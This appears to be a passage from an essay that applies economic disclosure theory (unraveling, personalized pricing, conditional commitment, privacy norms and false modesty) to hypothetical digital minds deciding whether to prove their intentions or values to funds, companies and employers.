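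The fund is still sceptical, since silence is always worth less than the 0.5 an average applicant would get. The minds that can give proofs end up at the disclosure threshold that makes silence worth the least, a result Smith credits to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). When half of all minds can give a proof, silence would be worth 0.5 if all of those minds disclosed and 0.46 if only those above 0.8 did. At the threshold they choose, it is worth 0.41. This happens without anyone intending it, because each mind discloses when its own type is worth more than the average of the silent pool and stays silent when its type is worth less, and both choices lower that average.

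A mind that proves something vague to protect its privacy may lose the benefit of ambiguity. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, allowed senders to make vague statements as well as exact ones, and found that in equilibrium each type either discloses fully or says nothing. A sender who knows nothing can safely say only that the truth lies somewhere in the full range. Anything narrower shows that the sender knows more, so the receiver will read it sceptically. If half of all minds can give a proof, a mind of type 0.35 would be rated 0.3 for proving only that it is above 0.3, and 0.41 for saying nothing.

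The meaning of silence also depends on what the silent party wants. In the savings example every mind wants the best terms, so the worst ones stay silent. Hummel and colleagues also considered senders whose interests are closer to the receiver's, such as managers who worry about an overvalued share price as much as an undervalued one. These managers disclose extremely bad news and withhold moderately bad news. A digital mind that didn't want more responsibility than it could be trusted with might do the same, and its silence would then suggest a mediocre type rather than a dangerous one.

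Jung and Kwon described how a silent manager can give himself away. If investors learn bad news from someone else, and the manager then releases information showing that things aren't as bad as they feared, investors can conclude that he had the information all along. Suppose a mind of type 0.3 has a proof of its type but stays silent and receives terms of 0.41. A former client then accuses it of breaking a promise, and the fund cuts its terms to 0.2. The mind would now gain by proving that its type is 0.3, but if the proof is older than the accusation, the fund will know that the mind was hiding it.

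### Ignorance that nobody can prove

In the running example a mind always knows its own type, but a real mind may not. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies when people who can certify only certain statements will reveal everything they know. Peppet retells one of its cases with the crate of oranges. Suppose the seller doesn't know how many oranges are inside and can't certify that he doesn't know. The buyer can't tell whether the seller is silent because there are few oranges or because he never counted them.

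The silent pool survives only because ignorant minds can't prove their ignorance. If they could, they would prove it and receive 0.5, the average type. The minds still silent would then all know their types, and the original argument would unravel the pool to 0. Being unable to prove ignorance also leaves an honest, ignorant mind worse off, since it gets the terms for silence instead of 0.5.

Minds may well be in this seller's position when asked about their intentions. Someone who has never controlled other people's savings may not know what he would do with them. A digital mind could be equally unsure of its motives, even though its file contains everything that produces them.

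A mind might also choose not to learn something about itself. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who starts out knowing no more than the receiver, chooses privately what to investigate, and then reports with limited ability to mislead. If the sender can prove news that is better than the receiver's starting belief, the sender reveals everything they have learned, but can still gain by being selective about what to learn.

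For example, suppose that 30 minds in 100 are reliable, and that the fund hires any mind with at least an even chance of being reliable. If each mind takes a perfect test, the fund hires 30. A laxer test might pass all 30 reliable minds and 30 of the other 70. Each mind that passes then has an even chance of being reliable, so the fund hires all 60. The fund knows everything that each mind knows, but each mind has avoided learning too much. Minds gain nothing from a laxer test when terms rise in exact proportion to the expected type, as they do in the savings example, because the better terms after good news cancel out the worse terms after bad news.

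### Whether the excuses wear out

Peppet accepts that cost and ignorance can both stop unraveling, but he doubts that they will protect privacy for long. Some costs will fall slowly because somebody has to pay for the systems, such as an employer's database that answers queries to confirm people's salaries. But signals are generally getting cheaper, so he finds only "limited reassurance" in costs. He thinks ignorance will matter even less, since firms usually know that their customers and employees have the information.

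The formulas support him on cost. The terms for silence exactly equal the cost of a proof, so if the cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the terms do too. The effect of doubt about whether a mind has a proof shrinks more slowly. If the share of minds with no proof falls a hundredfold, from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the terms for silence fall only about eightfold, from 0.24 to 0.03. Small amounts of cost and doubt also reinforce each other. With a cost of 0.1 and one mind in ten unable to give a proof, every mind below 0.35 stays silent, compared with 0.2 for the cost alone and 0.24 for the doubt alone.

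In corporate disclosure, whether silence stays ambiguous depends on the kind of information. Smith thinks that doubt about whether a firm has information plausibly explains silence about clinical trials, since outsiders don't know when the results will arrive. He finds this explanation less convincing for earnings, because a firm almost certainly has some useful information about them. Jiang expects investors to become more confident that the manager knows the figures as a scheduled earnings announcement approaches, which makes the manager more likely to disclose bad news. Both models still leave something out, since Smith reports that managers disclose bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay.

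Peppet's examples are mostly about things a person has done, such as driving, eating or turning up for work. Intentions are different because they partly concern situations that haven't arisen yet. An applicant may sincerely not know how it would respond to a temptation it has never faced. A test might also give a clear answer for most minds but not for the rest. If it failed for one mind in ten, and the fund couldn't tell a failed test from a hidden result, silence would still be worth 0.24 however cheap the test became.

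How long silence stays ambiguous depends on how the fund runs the test. If minds test themselves in private and show only results they like, the fund can't tell an untested mind from one with a bad result. If the fund watches the test, a mind that doesn't know its own type has good reason to take it, because it expects to earn 0.5 on average, more than it would by staying silent. The minds that refuse would then mostly be those that already expect a bad result.

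A failed test might also be provable. If the software certified that it had found no answer, minds with this certificate could distinguish themselves from silent ones and receive 0.5, as long as failure was unrelated to type. Silence among the remaining minds would unravel as before. But a mind that could rewrite itself to be unreadable could obtain the certificate on purpose, so the fund would have reason to doubt the certificate too.

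## The view that full openness can hurt the one who discloses

Some minds would have a reason to stay silent even if everyone had proof and could give it for free, because others could use the proof against them. The unraveling argument assumes that every type wants the receiver to believe it is a higher type. This assumption fails when the hidden fact is the most someone would pay or the least they would accept, because anyone who learns it can insist on exactly that amount.

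### Proving what one would pay

Suppose a digital mind wants to rent a faster computer, and only one company offers them. The mind knows its value, meaning the most it would pay, but the company knows only that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company names a price, which the mind accepts or declines. At a price of p, a share 1 − p of minds accept, so the company earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0.5. Minds with values below 0.5 go without. The other half gain 0.25 each on average, so the average gain across all minds is 0.125.

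Now suppose each mind can prove its exact value for free. A mind that proves its value is 0.8 pays 0.8 and gains nothing, whereas if it stayed silent it would pay 0.5 and gain 0.3. Since no mind gains from a proof, all of them can stay silent and the price can stay at 0.5. But Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2022) worked through this example with a shopper and a monopolist in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, and found that there is also an equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody has a reason to change what they do) with full disclosure. Suppose the company assumes that a silent mind has the highest possible value, because buyers would want to hide a high value. It then charges silent minds 1. No mind gains by staying silent at that price, so they may as well prove their values. Every mind gets a computer, and the company takes the whole benefit.

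Unlike the better applicants to the savings fund, these minds disclose only because the company expects it, and each would have been at least as well off if nobody could prove anything.

All-or-nothing proofs can't improve on silence for any mind. Every mind whose value exceeds the price the company charges silent minds stays silent, because proving its value would leave it with nothing. The silent group therefore always includes the highest-value minds, and the company's best price for such a group is never below 0.5.

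The same arithmetic applies to a mind that sells its work. If a job is worth 1 to an employer, and applicants' minimum acceptable wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the employer does best by offering 0.5. An applicant that proves it would work for 0.2 is offered 0.2 instead.

### Proving only a bracket

A mind can do better if it can prove something vaguer. Suppose a mind with a value below 0.5 can prove only that its value is below 0.5, much as a student card suggests that its holder can't pay much. The company then charges 0.25 to minds that give this proof and 0.5 to everyone else. Minds with values between 0.25 and 0.5 can now rent a computer, and nobody pays more than before.

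Ali and colleagues extended this idea to a series of brackets, each half as wide as the one above it: ½ to 1, ¼ to ½, ⅛ to ¼ and so on. Each mind proves only which bracket it is in, and the company charges the lowest value in that bracket because charging more would reduce its income. If it raised the price for the ¼ to ½ bracket from 0.25 to 0.3, a fifth of those minds would refuse, and its average income per mind in that bracket would fall from 0.25 to 0.24.

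| What minds prove | Minds' average gain | Company's average income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Whether their value is below ½ | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| Their bracket | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Their exact value | 0 | 0.5 |

With brackets, every mind rents a computer at an average price of one third. The average value is one half, so the average gain is one sixth.

These groups don't unravel, because the price depends on the lowest member, whereas the savings fund's terms for silence depended on the average. The mind with the lowest value already pays what it would pay alone, so it gains nothing by leaving, even though the others make it look richer than it is. A mind in the middle of a group would only raise its price by proving its exact value. If it proved some other range, such as 0.2 to 0.3, the company would assume its value was at the top of that range.

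*Voluntary Disclosure in Bilateral Transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about an informed party who faces somebody with market power. The informed party does best by planning to disclose only part of what it knows, because partial disclosure makes the other side less inclined to demand terms that would prevent worthwhile deals.

Brackets make a better outcome possible but don't guarantee it, since full disclosure remains an equilibrium even when minds can prove ranges. Ali and colleagues also found that if sending any proof costs even a little, the only equilibrium is for every mind to stay silent. In any group that sent a proof, the company would set the price so that some member gained less than the proof cost, so that member would have done better to say nothing. In the savings example, by contrast, a cost of 0.1 kept only the lowest fifth of minds silent.

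Making silence take a little effort has the opposite effect. Suppose minds can prove only their exact value, and opting out takes some effort. Whatever price silent minds get, some silent mind has a value so close to it that its gain from silence isn't worth the effort, so it discloses. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium. The bracket equilibrium survives even if saying nothing at all takes effort, because nobody in it is completely silent. Whether minds keep anything to themselves could therefore depend on something as minor as whether the company's form shares their data by default.

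### Almost any outcome is possible

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, generalized the example to any situation that meets three conditions:

- The discloser never gains by fully revealing its type, compared with leaving the receiver uncertain.
- For every true statement the discloser might make, the receiver can suspect a worst type, meaning one whose treatment nobody able to make that statement would prefer to the treatment their own type would get if known.
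- Types vary continuously, and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs is enough to make it settle on a response close to any of its best ones. (The formal condition is more technical.)

An outsider who knows every mind's type could sort the minds into groups by a fixed rule and tell the receiver only which group each mind belongs to. Economists call choosing such a rule information design. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang proved that, for any such rule, voluntary disclosure without an outsider has an equilibrium whose average payoffs to the two sides are as close as one likes to those the rule would give.

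The proof gives each group its own true statement, of the form "my type is one of these". The receiver treats a mind that says anything else as the worst type that could have said it, so no mind gains by departing from its group's statement. But the outsider might put some minds of type 0.6 in one group and some in another, whereas minds choosing for themselves would all pick the better group. The proof therefore cuts the scale into very thin slices and gives each whole slice to one group. One group might get the types from 0.600 to 0.601 and another those from 0.601 to 0.602, which gives nearly the same mixture without splitting any single type.

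In the rental example, this means almost any division is possible as long as the company averages at least 0.25, the minds average at least 0, and the two add up to no more than 0.5. At best, the minds' average gain is close to 0.25, which is twice what it would be without proofs. Brackets can't achieve this, because it requires statements that cover several separate ranges. At worst, the minds gain almost nothing and the company still earns about 0.25, so the minds lose nearly all they would have gained without proofs and the company is no better off.

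We can rule out that last outcome by assuming that minds get a tiny satisfaction from telling the whole truth. A mind that the price shuts out would then prove its value and rent at that value, so every worthwhile deal would go through. But the company could still take the entire benefit.

The result also needs each type to be rare. Suppose that six out of ten minds have a value of 1 and four have a value of 0.4. The company charges 1 and earns 6, since charging everyone 0.4 would earn only 4. An outsider could help by grouping two richer minds with the four poorer ones. The company would charge this group 0.4, because six sales at 0.4 earn more than two at 1, and each of the two richer minds would gain 0.6. But minds that speak for themselves can't keep the group that small, because the other four richer minds can also truthfully say "my value is either 0.4 or 1". Once they do, the company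 goes back to charging 1.

Full openness can hurt the one who discloses even when no money is involved. Suppose a committee needs a digital mind's consent to raise a limit from 0. The mind would like the limit to be 0.3 and dislikes a limit above that as much as one equally far below, while the committee wants it as high as possible. If the committee knows the mind's preferences, it proposes 0.6, which the mind likes no better than 0 and so just barely accepts. *From Design to Disclosure* covers this kind of bargaining, as well as insurance, where a monopoly insurer that knows a customer's exact risk offers her a policy she is only just willing to buy. It leaves open whether customers gain from being allowed to disclose their risks, since that depends on which equilibrium they end up in.

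Ali and colleagues emphasize in the abstract of their January 2026 revision that proof can strengthen the discloser even when the other party holds the bargaining power. This is a fair description of the best case, but the theorem does not make that case likelier than the worst. A company that sets the prices may also have more influence than its customers over what everyone comes to expect.

### Whether good intentions can be exploited

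These examples are about what a mind would pay or accept, but the main threat to opt-in mental privacy comes from proofs of good intentions. The savings fund nearly matches the case that Ali, Kleiner and Zhang use to show what happens without their first condition. There, the receiver has the same loss rule as the fund, the discloser always wants better terms, and full disclosure is the only outcome.

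But the fund's rule gives each mind terms equal to its type, and a real fund might not be so generous. Suppose it knows that a mind is trustworthy and that the mind's next-best offer is a much worse job. It could entrust the mind with most of the savings and pay it just enough to keep it from taking the other job. The fund and its clients would then benefit from the mind's good character, but the mind would gain little from proving it. Proving its loyalty could even lower its pay, since a mind that has shown it would never abandon its clients has also shown that it won't leave over money.

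How much a mind gains by proving its good intentions therefore depends heavily on who sets the terms. Occasional bargaining power doesn't help much. If a coin toss decides which side makes the final offer, the proof matters only when the other side wins the toss, and then it still does the mind no good.

Competition helps customers more. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman studied two firms at opposite ends of a line from −1 to 1, with a customer in between. Her distance from a firm represents how badly its product suits her, and buying from that firm costs her an amount equal to the distance on top of the price. If customers are spread evenly along the line and can't prove anything, each firm charges 2. If they can prove their exact position, a customer near the right-hand end does best to show it to the left-hand firm and say nothing to the right-hand one. The left-hand firm sees that she prefers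 its rival, so it cuts its price to its cost, which is 0. The right-hand firm can tell from her silence that she is nearby but not how near, and it charges 1. A customer near the middle shows her position to both firms. Average spending, including the cost of distance, falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

A digital mind with two possible employers could use the same tactic by showing the one it likes less how much it prefers the other. This works only if the mind can disclose to one employer at a time and the employers don't share what they learn. If the mind published the proof, the employer it prefers would also see how strong the preference is.

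### When the audience's tastes are unknown

A mind that doesn't know who will read its proof faces a different risk. Proof of complete loyalty to an employer would reassure the employer, but it may worry a regulator who wants to know whether the mind would report a crime. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, showed that such uncertainty can keep some risk-averse disclosers silent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three equally common types of mind. Devoted minds would do anything for their employer, principled minds are loyal but would report a crime, and indifferent minds don't care about the employer. An employer gives devoted minds terms of 1, principled minds 0.6 and indifferent minds 0, while a regulator gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. Each mind thinks the reader of its proof is equally likely to be the employer or the regulator. A principled mind that proves its type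 gets 0.6 for certain, while a devoted or indifferent mind that does so gets either 1 or 0.

If all three types stay silent, both readers value a silent mind at the average, about 0.53, so the principled minds disclose. Half the remaining silent minds are devoted and half are indifferent, so both readers now value a silent mind at 0.5. A devoted mind gets 0.5 for certain by staying silent, or an even chance of 1 or 0 by disclosing. If it dislikes risk, it stays silent, and the process stops.

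Silence is no longer a sign of a bad type here, because the middling type discloses. Both of Bond and Zeng's conditions are necessary. If minds cared only about their average terms, those with the highest average would disclose and the silent pool would unravel as usual. The more minds dislike risk, the more of them stay silent. Fewer stay silent when the audience dislikes risk, because it is unsure what a silent mind is like and offers it worse terms.

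*Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng's summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites studies showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't disclose them. The pattern fits their prediction about extremes, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Hardly anybody prefers a low-ranked school or a dirty restaurant, so schools and restaurants have little doubt about what their audience wants. The best may stay silent because they feel they have nothing to prove. Politicians' tax returns are a better example, since a high income might impress some voters, while a low one would excuse a politician known to have paid little tax.

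### Disclosing only to those who bind themselves

A mind that fears exploitation might offer to disclose only if the other side commits to using the information in an agreed way. Digital minds may be unusually good at this, because two programs that can read each other's code can each check what the other will do before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea in 2004 to solve the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and betrays any other program, gives the other player a reason to submit the same program.

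*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends the approach to players with private information. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that looks at the other players' devices and then decides whether to reveal its owner's type to each of them and what action to take. If all the devices match the agreed plan, the players reveal their types and carry it out. If one player submits something else, the others punish that player and do not reveal their types to that player. Peters and Szentes's earlier devices could also punish players who refused to reveal their types, but they revealed their owners' types unconditionally, so a punishing player could still be exploited.

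Their example of what the condition adds is a border dispute, told here with invented numbers. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory worth 1. If Country 2 refuses, they fight for all of it, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. It therefore expects 0.7 from war if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Country 2 is strong, so it offers 0.1. A weak country accepts, but a strong one fights, which leaves Country 1 with an expected 0.1.

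A strong Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, and Country 1 would then offer 0.7 to avoid a war. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is Country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain 0.2 from a sneak attack on that site, and Country 2 would lose 0.3. Country 1 would lose 0.3 if it attacked the wrong site, so it attacks only if it knows which one is weak. Inspection would therefore leave the strong Country 2 with 0.4, less than the 0.7 it expects from war. So it keeps the inspectors out and the two countries go to war, even though it could have proved its strength for free.

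Now suppose that Country 2's device admits inspectors only if Country 1's device is bound not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.8 to a strong country. The strong country gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and Country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1, because they avoid the losses of a war. Country 1 still offers 0.1 to a country that doesn't prove its strength, so the commitment doesn't leave it worse off if Country 2 is weak.

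A zero-knowledge proof of strength would also solve this problem, because Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the location of its weak point. Such a proof wouldn't help the mind renting a computer, because the value it would be proving is itself the dangerous fact. That mind needs a promise about how the company will use the number.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem. A set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if some joint plan would produce it and each player, knowing its own type, gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. Without verifiable disclosure, the plan would also have to give every player a reason to report its type honestly, and Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that this requirement can make fully efficient bargaining impossible.

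In the rental example, minds could agree to prove their values to a company whose device charges half of whatever they prove. A mind with a value of 0.3, which rented no computer when the price was 0.5, would then rent one for 0.15. Every mind would do at least as well as it did at the old price, and the company would still average 0.25. But being able to set conditions on disclosure doesn't determine whose conditions prevail. The theorem also allows a plan in which the company charges 99 percent of the proven value, because a mind that rejects the plan might get no computer at all.

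DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well very transparent agents could cooperate, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. Both sides must be able to bind themselves and show that they have. A digital mind might manage this, but a fund run by people would need something like a contract with penalties, which is a poor safeguard against misuse that nobody can detect. The devices in the theorem are also brittle, because they check for particular devices and can reject one that would behave in exactly the same way. They do this to avoid an endless loop in which each device waits for the other's decision. DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version out of computer programs that can cooperate with a wider range of partners. It is an approximate equilibrium, so a player could gain at most a little by departing from it.

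Conditional disclosure protects a mind from some of the consequences of being known, but it also removes a reason to stay silent. When the company charged every silent mind 0.5 and could charge the others their exact values, no mind gained by disclosing. Once the company binds itself to charge half of any proven value, every mind with a value between 0 and 1 does better by proving it. Only a mind with a value of exactly 1 does equally well either way, so the company can assume that silent minds have a value of 1 and charge them that much. A mind with a value of 0.6 that refuses on principle to disclose used to pay 0.5 for a computer and now goes without one.

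## The view that norms of discretion can keep minds private

A mind that refuses on principle to prove anything gets worse terms because other minds don't refuse. If custom kept all of them silent, the fund would have no reason to offer any particular one worse terms, and each would get the average terms of 0.5. Posner, who thought legal protection of privacy was futile, gave an example of such a custom.

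In his example, as Peppet retells it, beautiful people would gain by wearing little or no clothing, because it would show how attractive they were. Anyone who stayed covered would seem less attractive, so others would undress too, until everyone was a nudist. A norm against nudity may have arisen for many reasons, including the inefficiency of widespread nudity, but whatever its origin, it stops this unraveling.

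Peppet doubts that norms will do the same for a salary or a driving record. He thinks privacy norms work best for information that has little economic value but arouses a lot of curiosity, such as gossip. He cites the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who in 1996 described norms against asking for or passing on facts that do little except titillate. Peppet expects such norms to develop less often when information is valuable and some people want to be free to disclose it. He allows exceptions, such as college applicants who withhold respectable test scores, perhaps because their group thinks the test is unfair.

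The nudity example is also a poor model for minds because clothes hide less than silence does. People can judge a clothed stranger's looks fairly well, so a beautiful person gives up little by getting dressed. A mind of type 1 that stays silent gives up half of what it could get.

### Asking, volunteering and drawing conclusions

A norm of discretion can forbid people to ask about a fact, to volunteer it, or to draw conclusions when somebody doesn't mention it.

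A norm against asking, like a statute that forbids the question, leaves people free to volunteer, as in Frank's hiring example. In a real case, a woman was telling employers that she didn't want children soon, and one of Peppet's students felt she had to say something similar, true or not. But a taboo on asking still helps, because a direct question removes an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of all minds would never think to mention their intentions unless somebody asked. If the fund doesn't ask, it can't tell these minds from ones hiding a bad result, so silence is worth 0.41, as it was when half of all minds had no proof to give. Once the fund asks everyone, not having thought to mention it no longer explains silence, and silence is worth 0.

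A norm against drawing conclusions would require the fund to give silent applicants 0.5 whatever it suspected. Unraveling would then stop after its first step. Nobody would be worse off for refusing, so this norm would fulfill the promise of opt-in mental privacy better than the other two. But the silent applicants would all be worth less than 0.5, and only 0.25 on average, and the fund's expected loss on each would be four times what it would be at an offer of 0.25. The fund would be tempted to cheat, and other people would find this hard to detect because it could always give another reason for a low offer.

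A norm against volunteering proofs about one's own mind works like the norm against public nudity, in that other people enforce it by ridiculing or shunning whoever discloses.

### How strong the sanction must be

A sanction of c on disclosure, like a burden of c in producing a proof, silences only minds below 2c. Keeping everyone silent takes a sanction of 0.5, the most any mind can gain by disclosing when all the others stay silent. With a sanction of 0.3, minds above 0.6 disclose anyway and accept the disapproval. Those below 0.6 stay silent and get 0.3 each, instead of the 0.5 that the norm was supposed to secure for them.

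Unlike a fee, disapproval often fades as the behaviour becomes more common. Suppose only silent minds disapprove of disclosure, and the sanction is proportional to their share of all minds. It is 0.4 when everyone is silent, so at first minds above 0.9 gain by disclosing. Once they do, only nine-tenths of minds still disapprove, and the sanction falls to 0.36. Silence is now worth 0.45, so minds above 0.81 disclose. Each round removes a tenth of the minds still silent, and their share shrinks towards zero. If the sanction had stayed at 0.4, four-fifths of minds would have remained silent.

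If the sanction starts at 0.6 instead, the process runs the other way. Suppose half of all minds have already disclosed. The sanction is then 0.3 and silence is worth 0.25, so every mind below 0.55 prefers silence. At the next step every mind below 0.605 does, and eventually all of them are silent again. Under a custom of this kind, everyone ends up silent if the sanction at full strength is above 0.5, and everyone discloses if it is below 0.5.

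Minds also differ in how much they want to enforce the norm. Those below 0.5 benefit when everyone is silent, but those above 0.5, like the fund itself, would do better if the fund knew their types. A mind that is conspicuously eager to punish boasting might therefore reveal that its own type is low. The norm would be safer if minds above 0.5 supported it too, for reasons unrelated to their terms.

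### Nagel's defence of reticence

According to D'Arcy's review *Concealment And Exposure*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel held in his 1998 essay of the same name that people's inner lives are too unruly to put on display. He thought people can deal with one another only because they hold back much of what they think and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. Without these habits, private feelings would cause constant quarrels, and the public would police what people think.

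In one of Nagel's examples, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a writer at a cocktail party meets someone who recently published a hostile review of his book. They talk, a little stiffly, about real estate, and neither mentions the review. Both know about it, so their discretion hides nothing, but it spares them from having to respond. Nagel's conventions are therefore partly about which facts people act on together, and a fund that followed them could suspect a silent applicant without making an issue of it.

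This needn't be dishonest. D'Arcy stresses that the people who follow these conventions understand and share them. *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006) argues that lying always deceives, but letting someone remain ignorant need not. A mind of type 0.1 that gets 0.5 by staying silent hasn't deceived a fund that knows the silent group includes such minds.

But Nagel's argument depends on a boundary between private matters and those that call for a shared response. Envy, boredom and sexual fantasy are private, but a plan to steal a client's savings is harder to call private. His defence is strongest for thoughts that a well-designed proof of intentions would leave out anyway, and weakest for the intentions it would reveal.

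Nagel treated a great deal as private. He thought it wrong to challenge Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court over Anita Hill's accusations of sexual harassment, which Thomas denied. Nagel was sure the accusations were true but thought them irrelevant to Thomas's fitness for office. Treating so much as private can protect people who do serious harm. The philosophy paper *Open Secrets* discusses the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose harassment of actresses was widely known in Hollywood but, according to press accounts, went largely unmentioned because of a "tacit code" of silence. As Gardner notes in his review *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, Nagel accepted that people have used appeals to privacy to mask grotesque abuses. In the savings example, the discretion that protects a shy mind also protects a thief, at the expense of the fund's clients.

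Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the conflicts Nagel wants to avoid mostly come from other social norms. For example, if people expect a betrayed wife to end her marriage and she doesn't want to, she has to let her husband know that she knows without anyone else noticing. Privacy then helps her evade what others expect of her. Hanson suspects that this kind of evasion is the core function of privacy, though he grants that it can be useful when the other norms are too strict. He also thinks that vague privacy norms let people enforce rules selectively by quietly exposing their rivals. If he is right, a custom of discretion would protect the minds of people with powerful friends better than other people's.

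### When good news looks bad

Harbaugh and To (2017) show in *False Modesty* that volunteering good news can backfire even when nobody disapproves of it, if the receiver has its own information about the discloser. Suppose the fund hears from one former client of each applicant, and the chance that the client speaks well of a mind equals the mind's type. If the fund learns nothing else, it rates a mind at 2/3 after a good report and 1/3 after a bad one. A silent mind of type t therefore expects a rating of 1/3 + t/3, which is 0.47 for type 0.4 and 0.63 for type 0.9.

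Now suppose that the only available proof is a certificate that a mind's type is at least 0.4, and that by custom nobody shows it. If one mind breaks the custom, the fund has to guess its type. If the certificate earned terms of 0.5, only minds between 0.4 and 0.5 would gain by showing it, because better minds could stay silent and expect more than 0.5 from their clients' reports. The fund therefore has reason to suspect that the mind only just qualifies, and it offers 0.4. No mind gains by showing the certificate on those terms, since even a mind of type 0.4 expects 0.47 if it stays silent. The custom survives without any penalty for breaking it, and Harbaugh and To show that this can happen even when the fund's own information is very weak.

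But the opposite custom can survive too. If the fund expects every mind above 0.4 to show its certificate, it takes silence to mean a type below 0.4, so every mind that qualifies shows it. Which custom prevails depends on which minds show the certificate at first. If only those between 0.4 and 0.7 do, the fund thinks less of certificates, so minds above 0.64 stop showing them, then those above 0.56, then those above 0.44, and finally everyone. If every mind from 0.4 to somewhat above 0.8 shows it at first, the rest start showing it too. Harbaugh and To suggest that this could explain lasting differences between cultures, such as the German custom of using full academic titles and the English one by which doctors go from "Dr" to "Mr" when they join the Royal College of Surgeons.

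In a third outcome, called countersignaling, middling minds show the certificate and the best ones don't. If a mind of quality t has a t³ chance of a good word, which makes a good word a clearer sign of a very good mind, there is a stable outcome in which minds between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate. Minds above 0.87 stay silent and trust their reputations, although this groups them with minds that don't qualify. This fits the reluctance to post hygiene grades that the 2018 version of *False Modesty* notes even among restaurants with an A.

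Harbaugh and To also collected their own data in 2004 on how economists with doctorates at 26 Californian state universities described themselves. They telephoned at odd hours and on holidays to reach the voicemail greetings. At universities with doctoral programmes in economics, 6 of 128 economists used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their greeting, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. On course syllabuses, 1 of 124 used a title, compared with 29 of 70 elsewhere. This fits the theory, because students at the more prestigious universities already expect their teachers to have doctorates, so a title adds little and might look anxious. But the data can't rule out that the prestigious departments are simply more informal.

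Respectable silence of this kind is fragile in three ways:

- If the certificate requires a type above 0.5, even a mind that only just qualifies gains by showing it, so universal silence can't last.
- If the fund starts with a low opinion of applicants, a modest certificate is good news. When the average type is about 1/3 and low types are the most common, every mind above 0.4 shows the certificate. A new kind of mind that people distrusted could therefore not afford to be modest.
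- If certificates are finer, the good minds separate. Suppose there is a second certificate for types above 0.6. Minds that qualify for it show it, so a silent mind must be below 0.6 and can expect at most 0.34. Minds between 0.4 and 0.6 then show theirs too.

A proof of a mind's exact type is the finest possible certificate. If a mind proves it is type 1, the fund can't suspect it of being anything less, and that mind could expect only 2/3 from silence. False modesty therefore offers no protection in the original savings example, where minds can prove exactly what they are. It could help only if the available proofs were coarse and fairly easy to obtain.

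### How discretion breaks down

A sanction strong enough to keep every mind silent may not apply to every mind. Suppose half of all minds are exempt, perhaps because they belong to a community that admires openness, and the rest face a sanction of 0.5. If the fund can't tell which minds are exempt, the better exempt minds disclose, which lowers the value of silence and gives the best of the others a reason to disclose despite the sanction. The value of silence settles at about 0.35, and non-exempt minds above 0.85 disclose and accept the full sanction. If the fund can tell which minds are exempt, only the exempt minds unravel, and silence is still worth 0.5 to the rest.

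A single receiver with a lot to offer can also make the norm fail. A sanction of 0.5 is enough to keep everyone silent when the best mind stands to gain 0.5. If a much larger fund offers terms worth five times as much, the same sanction keeps only the lowest fifth of applicants silent. This supports Peppet's point about economic value, because peers' disapproval doesn't usually grow in proportion to the money at stake.

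The norm also depends on people noticing when somebody breaks it. Public nudity is easy to notice, but a mind can send a proof to the fund alone, and the fund has good reason to keep quiet about it. If other minds detect one disclosure in five, a sanction of 0.5 deters a risk-neutral mind no more than a sanction of 0.1 that is sure to be imposed, and again only the lowest fifth stay silent. A mind can also avoid looking boastful by having a former employer or an auditor disclose its good news. Harbaugh and To suggest this use of third parties as a way for the subject not to seem too eager.

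Finally, minds that dislike the norm can leave. If moving to a place where proofs are normal lowers a mind's payoff by 0.05, every mind of type above 0.1 does better by moving and proving its type than by staying silent at home. The best minds gain the most, so they have the most reason to go first. The norm can therefore deter a mind only by the sanction or the loss from moving to avoid it, whichever is smaller. For software, that loss might be little more than the effort of transferring a file.

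### Minds that can be copied

There is no evidence about how customs would work among minds that can be copied, so the rest of this section relies on reasoning from the same model.

Copying seems likely to make a norm against volunteering harder to enforce. Copies with the same intentions have the same type, so a proof by one can establish the type of all. Suppose a mind of type 1 has 100 copies, each applying to a different fund. If one copy publishes a proof, all 100 can get terms of 1 instead of 0.5, for a total gain of 50. If other minds then shun only the copy that published it, the group loses 0.5. The sanction works only if they shun every copy, including the 99 that said nothing. The group could even make an extra copy to publish the proof and then delete that copy, leaving only copies that kept quiet to shun.

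Other effects of copying would help the norm. If a mind finds boasting distasteful, its copies probably will too, so discretion could spread without enforcement. A fund that had employed one copy would also have a good idea of what the next was like, so a good mind could rely on its copies' reputation and say nothing, as the best restaurants seem to do.

Both of these effects depend on the mind's maker. A company that sells copies of a mind wants buyers to know how trustworthy the copies are. It can publish the proof even if it has made the copies reticent, so the norm would have to bind the company too.

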